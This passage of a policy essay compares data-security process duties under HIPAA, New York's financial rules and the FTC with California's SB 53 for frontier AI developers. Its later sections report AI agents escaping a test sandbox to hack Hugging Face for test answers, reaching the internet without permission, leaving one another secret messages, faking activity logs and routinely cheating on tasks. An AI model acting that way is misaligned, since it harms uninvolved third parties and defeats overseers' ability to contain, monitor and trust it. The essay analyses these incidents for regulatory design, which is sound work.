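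Even so, the study is good evidence against a large effect on the number of breaches, and a small effect has a plausible explanation. Notification deters a company only if customers react. In George Mason University's *George Mason research reveals massive failures in U.S. cybersecurity laws* (2024), Greenwood blames a "general numbness" to breach announcements. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, found no evidence that a large breach at a US retailer reduced its revenue. This is only one retailer, but if customers generally behave this way, a company that only has to announce its breaches has little reason to prevent them. In a later essay, *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, Thaw (2015) recommended making disclosure part of a broader set of security rules.

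### New York's named controls and yearly certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services proposed its cybersecurity rules in September 2016, and a revised version took effect on 1 March 2017. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff called them "tough, fair, and a national model" in the title of an article (*New York’s Financial Cybersecurity Regulation*). According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally*, the department regulates more than 3,000 institutions, including banks and insurers.

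The rules begin with a risk assessment, as HIPAA does, but give the company less choice about what to do next. In 2021 the FTC rewrote its Safeguards Rule along similar lines. That rule implements the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial companies that aren't banks, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. Its 2003 version had let them choose nearly all of their own safeguards. Most of the new requirements took effect in June 2023.

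| Subject | New York's rules | FTC Safeguards Rule since the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Written, and reviewed every year | Written, with criteria for rating each risk |
| Named controls | Multi-factor authentication, encryption and a yearly simulated attack, with some approved substitutes | Much the same |
| Yearly accountability | Signed certificate filed with the regulator | Written report to the company's own board |
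| Breach reports | Within 72 hours | Within 30 days, if at least 500 consumers are affected |
| Fine for a first violation | Yes | Generally no |

The certificate changes what the regulator has to prove. Nixon Peabody's *NYDFS agrees to $1.8 million data breach settlement with two life insurers* (2021) reports that the insurers agreed to pay in 2021 after phishing attacks exposed customers' data. The department alleged that they had not fully adopted multi-factor authentication or an equivalent, and had falsely certified their compliance for 2018. Both allegations concern fairly simple facts, so the department didn't have to argue that their risk assessments were inadequate. But the case also shows that a certificate can be empty paperwork, since the insurers had signed one while the control was incomplete. Since amendments in 2023, a company that doesn't comply must file an acknowledgement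 describing the gaps.

*What Work* (2021), Grindal's Georgia Tech dissertation, compared New York's rules with a Massachusetts data-security law, the HITECH Act and the FTC's case against Wyndham. Grindal compiled breach reports that companies had to file with states and applied segmented time-series regression, which fits one trend to the breaches before a rule and another to those after it, then tests whether the number shifted when the rule took effect. The models accounted for rules that took effect in phases and for changes in reporting requirements.

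Only New York's rules had a detectable effect, with about 27 fewer breaches in the following year. With 3,000 institutions, that would be about one breach avoided for every 110. The estimate covers a single year, so the drop may reflect a round of easy fixes. The same may be true of the early fall in external breaches at hospitals that were paid to attest to a risk analysis.

Chance is another possible explanation. If each of four tests had a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one would be about 19%. The method also uses the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the rule, which is risky when attackers keep changing their methods. Grindal warns that the effect does not generalise across contexts and that such rules are not a satisfactory answer to identity theft, fraud and cybercrime.

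Grindal suggests that differences in scope, content and penalties may explain why only New York's rules worked. Named controls can't be the whole explanation, because Massachusetts also requires companies to write a security programme, assess their risks and encrypt personal data on laptops. But Massachusetts, unlike New York, doesn't require companies to file a yearly certificate, and its rules cover businesses of every kind, most of which have no regulator that routinely examines their security.

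*A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules* (Dinerman, 2024) gives some support for routine supervision. This dissertation compared publicly traded financial companies with companies in other industries from 2005 to 2020. It found significant differences in the likelihood and severity of breaches, which it attributes to the federal safeguards rules. Those rules named few controls in that period, but examiners visited banks regularly. However, the original rules took effect between 2001 and 2003, before the data begin, so the study can't compare breaches before and after them. Banks may have had better security even without the rules, because thieves have always had a reason to attack them.

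Fewer breaches also don't necessarily mean less harm. Frailey (2024) found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reduced the number of stolen data sets that criminals traded by 60%, but not the total amount of data available to them.

### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

Pollution rules are a better test of planning duties because their results are easier to observe. In the 1990s, 14 states, including Massachusetts, adopted management-based rules that required plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) compares plants subject to these rules with plants elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants.

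Plants with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases more than plants without one. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent instead of filtering the waste. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the national averages Massachusetts used to judge its own programme. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that companies that plan voluntarily may owe their good results to skill and motivation rather than to their management systems. That is less of a problem here, because a state law makes unmotivated companies plan too.

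Another study of state programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also found strong evidence of an effect on pollution. But the figures in this research come from the plants' own reports to a federal inventory. According to the paper, better monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. Some of the improvement could therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution.

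Factories have two advantages over hospitals here. Toxic chemicals cost money to buy and to dispose of, so a plan may reveal changes that pay for themselves. A plant can also measure how many pounds it releases each year, and the federal inventory publishes the number. A hospital that encrypts its laptops may never find out whether it prevented a breach, and its patients can't compare its security with that of other hospitals.

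### Documents are cheaper to check than safety

An inspector can confirm in a few minutes that a risk analysis exists, but has to understand the company's network to judge whether it is accurate. Under early FTC orders, outside assessors often made only the first check. A company that expects only that check will put its effort into passing it.

Thaw describes the same difficulty inside companies. Senior managers can supervise a security team effectively only if they can recognise its mistakes, and few can. They can easily follow a number such as the share of laptops with encryption, so companies tend to spend money on what such numbers measure. A company may therefore encrypt its laptops but still leave attackers another easy way in.

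Requiring specific controls can therefore also lead to narrow compliance. Still, encrypting a laptop protects the data on it even if the company does nothing more, while a document helps only if someone acts on it.

### Courts and regulators may accept the form as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of symbolic compliance by studying US employment law. The civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on what they had to do to prevent it. Employers responded with visible measures such as written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these to one another until most large employers had them. Judges then began to treat a grievance procedure as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether it worked. Employers had in effect helped write the law that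 applied to them, which Edelman called "legal endogeneity".

The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way, with companies offering training, audits and paper trails in place of real protection. If he is right, hiring more inspectors may not solve the problem, because once a court accepts that a document satisfies the law, the regulator may no longer be able to ask for more.

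Courts and regulators have only partly come to accept symbolic compliance in data security. The Fifth Circuit came close to doing so when it accepted M.D. Anderson's little-used encryption tool as compliance. Most FTC commissioners, however, refused to treat an assessor's approval as a defence for LifeLock, and OCR's auditors gave no credit for unused policy manuals. Edelman's theory identifies a real danger, but nobody has reliably measured how often it occurs in data security, because the main hospital study inferred symbolic adoption from breaches.

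### Penalties are rare and late

OCR rarely obtains a payment, and when it does, the payment comes years later, which weakens an already small incentive. The clinic in the earlier example expected to pay $250 a year for having no proper risk analysis. If the payment comes five years later and the clinic discounts future costs at 10% a year, that $250 is worth about $155 today. The manager who skipped the analysis may also have changed jobs by then.

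New York's penalties tend to be larger. In October 2025 eight car insurers agreed to pay more than $19m after hackers obtained personal data through websites that offered insurance quotes (Orrick 2025). The average was about $2.4m, compared with about $650,000 for payments to OCR in 2024. But these settlements also followed breaches, and the two life insurers settled two to three years after theirs. New York's advantage is that an executive has to sign the certificate every year, which gives that executive a personal reason to ask about security even without an investigation.

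### Written candour can be used against its author

A risk assessment is most useful when it describes problems bluntly, but if the company is later sued, that document may be the plaintiff's best evidence. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) to find out how companies deal with this conflict. Interviewees included 23 lawyers, as well as forensic investigators, insurers and regulators.

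After a breach, a company usually hires a security firm to investigate. Two legal rules may keep the findings out of a later lawsuit. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice, and work-product immunity covers material prepared because of expected litigation. To get this protection, the company typically has a lawyer hire the firm and direct its work. In 2020, however, a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security firm's report, which made many lawyers doubt that they could keep similar reports secret.

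About half of the 23 lawyers said they normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none of the 23 always encouraged one. One lawyer obtained written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One decision and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

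Lawyers particularly dislike written recommendations. Suppose an investigator proposes nine improvements and the company makes three. If the next attacker exploits a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the list proves the company knew about it. Many lawyers therefore prefer to pass on advice orally. Investigators objected that nobody can read out thousands of network addresses over the phone, that the employee who hears the advice may soon leave, and that IT directors need something in writing to win a larger budget.

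Court decisions reinforce the habit, because the more a report would help a company improve its security, the harder it is to keep out of court. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* describes a 2021 case in which a court refused to protect a breach report commissioned by the law firm Clark Hill, because its real aim was to get the investigators' security expertise, not legal advice. A legal guide on JD Supra warns that reports heavy on technical findings and proposed fixes look like business documents.

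Risk assessments done before a breach raise the same problem as investigations done afterwards, and courts rarely protect them from disclosure. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they tried to stop assessments from presenting a client's security in a bad light. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" before the client saw the document. Another told the security firm to leave a terrible assessment as a draft. The lawyers defend this by saying that security firms exaggerate dangers to sell more services, which is sometimes true. But an executive who reads only the toned-down version may not realise that a problem is urgent.

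Companies can have a strong incentive to soften their risk assessments. Suppose a blunt assessment would add $5m to the damages in a lawsuit, and the chance of such a lawsuit is 2% a year. The blunt assessment then adds an average of $100,000 a year to the company's expected damages, so the company saves money by softening it unless the blunt version would prevent more than $100,000 a year in losses.

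A duty to document findings doesn't remove this incentive. One lawyer said that when HIPAA requires a company to document its findings, the company prepares a separate report for that purpose. The regulator then receives a report written for it, while the candid findings stay elsewhere.

Most interviewees did not think fear of lawsuits stops companies from doing risk assessments, because the security benefits far outweigh the legal risk. The fear seems to affect mainly the content of the assessments. Interviews can't establish how common a practice is, and Schwarcz and colleagues did not measure whether companies without written reports had more breaches. A companion paper, *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), adds data on commercial relationships and a workshop that checked the findings. It also draws on 69 expert interviews and shares three authors with the first paper, so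 it is not independent confirmation.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting breach investigations whether or not a lawyer directs them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence about the attack. Companies could then write candidly without hiding the facts. The FTC's newer orders limit assessors' use of privilege, which gives the regulator more information but doesn't protect companies that write candidly.

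### What the better-performing rules have in common

The table compares the rules by the features that might explain their results. "Outside visibility" means that a regulator or the public regularly sees some information about the company's performance, even when nothing has gone wrong.

| Rule | Named controls | Outside visibility | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's financial rules | Yes | Yes, through supervision and yearly certificates | About 27 fewer breaches in the following year |
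| Older federal financial safeguards rules | Few | Yes for banks, through examinations | Differences in breach likelihood and severity |
| State pollution-planning laws | No | Yes, through public figures for each plant | Larger falls in toxic releases |
| Massachusetts data-security law | Yes | Little | None detected |
| HITECH Act | No | Little, except after a breach | None detected |
| FTC case against Wyndham | No | Little for other companies | None detected |
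| State notification laws | No, but most exempt encrypted data | Only after a breach | None detected |

Outside visibility fits the measured results best. All three rules with favourable results have it, and the other four mostly lack it. But comparing seven rules from different industries can't establish that visibility caused the results, and no study has varied it while holding the other features constant.

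There is less measured evidence that requiring named controls works as a general remedy. The Massachusetts law required them and had no detectable effect, while the pollution laws worked without them. The evidence is better that a specific legal benefit changes a specific practice, since hospital data and security chiefs' accounts both link notification exemptions to more encryption. Whether that change makes anyone safer depends on whether the legislature chose the right practice to reward.

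The pollution results also fit Coglianese and Lazer's prediction that planning works best when it uncovers changes that save money. Many security fixes don't save money, which is an argument for checking that companies carry out their plans.

The case for yearly certificates and for protecting candid assessments still rests on argument rather than measured results. Certificates make it easier to prove a violation and harder for an executive to claim ignorance, but no study separates their effect from that of the rest of New York's rules. The interviews give good reason to think that fear of lawsuits weakens written findings, but they don't show that protecting those findings would reduce breaches.

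New York's 2023 amendments could provide some of the missing evidence because they require independent audits only of larger companies, defined by revenue and number of employees. The FTC's Safeguards Rule excuses companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from the written risk assessment. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below each threshold, using a direct measure such as how quickly they install security updates. The New York comparison would test the effect of the audit. The FTC comparison would only come close to testing the effect of the written assessment, because the smaller companies are also excused from simulated attacks and the report to the board.

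## How far does the data-security record apply to AI developers?

The data-security record is a good guide to what companies do when they must produce documents that regulators rarely verify. It is a poorer guide to how closely a government could supervise AI developers, because they are few and can test much of what matters before anyone gets hurt. In its first year, though, California's SB 53 has worked much like the older rules. The clearest check on a developer's promises came from a watchdog group that read public documents. The incident-reporting requirement did not catch the year's best-known incident, and the Attorney General went to court only after one company's AI had attacked another company.

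### What differs between a hospital and an AI developer

Only a handful of companies are large enough to owe SB 53's main duties, whereas OCR has to police hospitals, insurers and doctors' offices across the country. The FTC had 40 staff for privacy and data security in 2019. If there were ten such developers, a staff that size could assign four people to each, compared with one person for every 75 of the 3,000 institutions that New York's financial regulator supervises. The developers can also afford the work, since a $2m safety test would cost the smallest of them at most 0.4% of a year's revenue. Process duties are therefore more promising for AI, but ten companies are too few for useful statistics, and the results were unclear even with thousands of hospitals.

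AI developers have fewer safeguards that they know will work than companies protecting personal data do. In most of its data-security cases, the FTC could argue that the danger was well known and the fix was cheap, but nobody has an equivalent of disk encryption for a model's behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found that these models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A regulator would struggle to prove what a careful developer should have done about the cheating. This makes process duties less promising, but there are few alternatives because a legislature can't prescribe controls that nobody has invented. Building a secure place to test a model, however, is largely ordinary computer security, so the FTC's argument applies to it almost directly.

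Disasters on the scale SB 53 covers should be too rare for their number to show whether a process duty works. If a duty halved the industry's yearly chance of one, from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without a disaster would rise only from 82% to 90%, so ten quiet years would be almost no evidence that the duty worked. Near misses are more common. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times during testing. If every developer counted such events the same way and reported them, the figures could serve as breach statistics for AI. They would have the same flaw, because a developer that watched its models more closely would find more.

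The victims of an AI accident may also be strangers to the developer, whereas a hospital or shop that loses records harms its own patients or customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and that Hugging Face had announced the breach days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. A developer gains little from protecting strangers unless they can make it pay for harming them. Process duties are therefore more necessary here than in data security, but less likely to work without enforcement. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, M is probably negative, so a regulator has to enforce both planning and follow-through.

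AI models change faster than hospitals' computer systems. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. OCR's recent settlements came three to six years after the breaches. With a delay that long, an AI developer would have replaced the model well before the penalty arrived. Risk assessments also become outdated sooner. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that new capabilities can appear unexpectedly after release, when even a good audit has ended. SB 53 helps a little by requiring a new summary with each new model. On balance, the pace makes process duties less promising unless regulators can act within months.

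Testing partly makes up for this. Before a model harms anyone, its developer can measure what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. Fortune (2026) reported that by late August OpenAI had put its unreleased model Astra in its highest category of cyber risk, and that it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls. A regulator could repeat or observe such a test instead of reading about it. According to Newsday, President Trump signed an executive order in June that created a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Hospitals can run simulated attacks on themselves, but no agency could supervise those tests at thousands of hospitals.

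Tests have their own risks. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could hack, and the agents broke in to get the test's answers. A model that steals the answers may hurt someone, and it also makes the test result invalid.

### What developers published under SB 53

SB 53 follows an approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) outlined in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and that supporters call "trust but verify". Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but notes that California has to choose how detailed developers' frameworks should be. Since finishing their work on the guide, one contributor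 has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

OpenAI's framework is specific enough for outsiders to check. The company published it in May 2026, and committed itself to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories:

- cyberattacks,
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons,
- harmful manipulation, and
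- loss of control.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then looked for the tiers in the documents accompanying OpenAI's next three major releases and found none, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had evaluated the models under an older scheme, its Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that had materialised in July.

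OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It says that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the May document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but only someone with access to its files could check. SB 53 also requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, however, so OpenAI would still have to show that its published evaluations covered what it had promised to assess.

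This was the group's second public accusation. In February, according to Fortune (2026), it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI disputed that accusation as well.

No outsider could have checked a hospital in this way, because hospitals do not publish their risk analyses. Public frameworks let anyone compare a company's promises with its conduct, which is an advantage over HIPAA. But they also give companies a reason to make vague promises. The Midas Project would have had little to look for if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control. Most of the public scrutiny has concerned OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether other developers keep their promises better or make vaguer ones.

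Reviewers disagree about how much such documents are worth. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings goes further, arguing that yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a "continuous feedback loop", and that the law turns debates about safety into a duty of care that courts can evaluate. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) counters that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", with no proof that a company can carry them out or has done so.

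The first year fits Stanford's view better. Courts can't enforce the act's language on due care, and the law mostly doesn't require the incident reports that a feedback loop depends on. At a hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said of the transparency law that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reports.

### Why the attack on Hugging Face was not a reportable incident

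At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar view in July. The attack injured nobody, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause is identical in the California, New York and Illinois laws and has three elements.

| Element | How it applies to the July attack |
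|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Doubtful in July, when nobody outside knew whether the agents had hidden what they did; stronger since |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such deception | Probably met, because the test measured hacking skill |
| It showed a material increase in catastrophic risk | The hardest to prove, because nobody was injured and the damage was limited |

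The first element looked different by the end of August, after METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This behaviour sounds much like deception. The third element remains a problem because officials would need a detailed report to judge whether an incident had increased the risk of a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control and the theft of a model reportable even if no harm followed.

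This gap matters for enforcement because OCR finds most of its cases through breach reports, and SB 53 gives California no comparable supply of reports. The state will publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but only from January 2027. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed.

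### What the authorities have done

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was already building an AI accountability programme in February (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states have jointly demanded an account from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of an FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

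On 15 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. He could still base an argument on SB 53, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. But the opening allegations read much like an FTC deception case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

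The first big case about a frontier developer's safety practices began after an intrusion and under a general law, as data-security cases usually do. The Attorney General also had trouble getting information. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) raised a similar objection in September, after OpenAI declined to give the congressman its logs. A regulator with routine access to the company would already have had some information when the case began.

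### Which failures could a risk assessment have caught?

OpenAI's agents misbehaved in several other incidents in 2026. The company had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It admitted at least 80 losses of control to the Attorney General, though the two figures may count different things. The time it took outsiders to learn the cause varied widely across four of the incidents.

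| Target | When | How OpenAI's role came out |
|---|---|---|
| A German wiki | May | OpenAI confirmed it in September, after Reuters had reported it |
| RubyGems, which distributes software code | May | It came to light after the Hugging Face attack |
| An Australian Medicare data portal | June | The Australian government learned of it in September |
| Hugging Face | July | OpenAI announced it five days after the victim disclosed the breach |

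A decent risk assessment should have caught the danger behind the July attack. OpenAI gave agents with strong hacking skills a hacking task, switched off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. Anyone following the steps in HHS's guidance would have listed the agents as a threat and the sandbox as a possible weakness. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so no assessor could have listed it. But an assessor could have assumed that the sandbox would fail one day and asked what else would contain the agents. Van der Merwe and colleagues had described almost the same accident in 2024, involving a hypothetical worm.

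OpenAI also had warnings. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). About 1,200 agents eventually found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

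OpenAI already had the facts at that point, like the organisations in OCR's audits that found risks and left them alone, so another document would not have helped much. An earlier risk assessment could have helped by stating which events must stop a test. A broader reporting duty might also have helped. If California had required a report within 15 days of the sightings in late May, its officials would have heard about them by about mid-June, several weeks before the attack. They might not have understood what the sightings meant, but they could have asked why the test was still running.

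OpenAI then took about a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026), and it learned this from Hugging Face, according to the complaint. A review of documents would probably have missed this weakness, because OpenAI had monitoring and could describe it. The early FTC assessors left the same kind of gap. Testing whether monitoring works means running an agent that tries to evade it and seeing whether anyone notices, which requires an outsider with access or an unusually independent insider.

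In the Australian case, most of the damage to trust came from the delay. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The same assessment of agents and their containment might have prevented the breach, but the government could have learned of it in June only through a report. Even a stricter SB 53 would not have been enough, because developers report to a state office in California and the act doesn't require them to tell the victim. Data-breach laws do require this, and lawmakers could easily borrow that part of the older system. However, a deadline that starts on discovery doesn't help when the developer hasn't noticed the breach.

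European law's reporting duty might have covered the Australian breach, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of that duty uncertain. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the Australian one. It also said nothing about the German wiki incident until a news agency published the story. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees said they had known of the incident for weeks. Voluntary disclosure has produced much useful detail about the Hugging Face attack, but these other cases are evidence against relying on it.

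Voluntary outside review has limits too. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the first warnings came in May. The researchers agreed not to look into how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Google and Facebook had similarly chosen the criteria for their own FTC assessments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of compliance, but only from 2030. The legislature dropped that requirement.

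Arnold and Llerena identify a further weakness in rules about internal use. If a company has to report only the assessments it makes, and the law sets no minimum for them, it can report less by assessing less. SB 53 has this weakness because its quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The July attack involved internal use, and one of the models was still unreleased.

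### Safety cases

A safety case is more demanding than a framework or a risk summary. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines how AI developers have begun to adopt them.

A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it down until each part rests on something a reader can check. For the July test, the main claim might have been that the agents could not damage anyone else's computers. That would have depended on at least three other claims: that the agents could not reach the internet, that someone would notice within minutes if they did, and that this person could and would stop the test. Each would have needed its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out or a timed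 drill. The sightings in May contradicted the first of these claims, and the decision on 27 June to carry on cast serious doubt on the third. A developer that kept its safety case up to date would have had to repair the argument or stop the test.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach, and the description can be accurate even if the approach is bad. A safety case, by contrast, can contain specific errors that regulators can identify and dispute even where no list of proven controls exists, which makes safety cases well suited to AI.

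Early safety cases are not very good. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while evading oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that it had "important gaps and shortcomings" given the importance of the decision to deploy a model. The reviewers blamed the state of the field more than the company. They also warned that published criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases, a milder form of the fear that makes lawyers soften security assessments. In any case, an argument that a model is incapable of something won't hold for long, because the next model may be capable of it.

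Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They missed the dangers that led to the fire. An AI developer that has already announced a release date is at least as tempted to assume from the start that its system is safe.

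The DeepMind reviewers think outside review can counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives. But the Nimrod team had an independent adviser, so hiring a reviewer doesn't guarantee that the gaps will be found. A reviewer who can rerun the tests, choose what to examine and publish the result is much more likely to find them. METR and Redwood had only some of that freedom when they studied the July attack.

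## Should developers be liable for a failed process, for the harm, or for both?

Developers should probably be liable for both, because the two kinds of liability fail in different situations. Liability for harm gives a developer little reason to fear damages far larger than it could pay, and a developer can satisfy a weak process duty by producing a document. Combining them covers some of these gaps and reduces the fines a regulator needs. But a badly designed combination can protect the public less than liability for harm alone, particularly if it gives a company immunity for completing paperwork.

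### Paying for all the harm

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes one of the fullest cases for strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues. He argues that the basic problem with advanced AI is that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. Governments can tax carbon emissions because the damage from each tonne is fairly easy to estimate. Nobody can similarly estimate a new model's damage in advance, but once a model has caused harm, victims can often trace the harm to its developer. Weil would therefore make the developer pay at that point.

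Strict liability also rewards developers for finding new precautions. Suppose nobody had yet invented the $2m safety test, and a developer could invent it for another $1m. Under strict liability, the developer would spend $3m to reduce its expected damages by $5m. Under negligence, it would gain nothing from inventing the test, because courts expect developers to use only established precautions.

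Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only if the risks exceed the benefits. If AI brings benefits that developers can't charge for, the government can subsidise those benefits instead of letting developers leave the costs of accidents to others.

Cooper and Kobayashi want a similar rule for data security, but with the FTC in charge. Companies would pay for the expected harm from breaches they cause, so the agency would no longer have to measure how careful a company was or should have been. They also expect strict liability to improve the market for cyber insurance, with insurers setting security requirements in their contracts. One advantage for AI is that an agency could collect on behalf of thousands of victims whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. However, insurers have no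 record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate prices, as they do for data breaches.

### Damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages don't deter the largest disasters. As Weil explains in Noema, an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care about harm beyond the point of bankruptcy. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

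In Weil's example, an AI system recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug by deceiving and pressuring them, and hides this from its operators. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, so ordinary damages come to $10m. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that risk is $2bn, which would be divided among the patients as punitive damages of $20m each.

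This would make the developer pay for the full catastrophic risk only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit were certain. If only one such system in ten led to both, the developer would expect to pay $200m for creating a $2bn risk. A court could correct for this by awarding $20bn, but an award that large might itself bankrupt the developer.

Current law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of ordinary damages. The multiple here is 200. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but prefers legislation, because developers need to know about the liability before they decide what to build.

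The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and has to make it earlier and with less information. That is a good reply to anyone who favours regulation instead, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

Weil's plan also depends on near misses. OpenAI's repeated losses of control during testing suggest that they are common, but nobody has a reason to sue over a near miss that causes no injury. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil has not abandoned the plan and was due to present it at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

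### Asking whether the builders were careful

The legal scholar Bryan Choi thinks strict liability directs attention to the technology and away from the people who make it. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he prefers negligence because it examines how those people designed, tested and maintained the system. Negligence covers much the same conduct as a process duty, but a court examines that conduct only after someone is hurt.

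Choi also doubts that strict liability will produce many new precautions, because it does so only if developers know, or can find out, how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, it merely penalises them for releasing the model. Choi accepts that this may give critics who think AI isn't ready for release a good reason to choose strict liability. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that Weil and Choi are each partly right. Developers don't know how to prevent a model from cheating, but OpenAI could have stopped the test after its staff saw agents reaching the internet.

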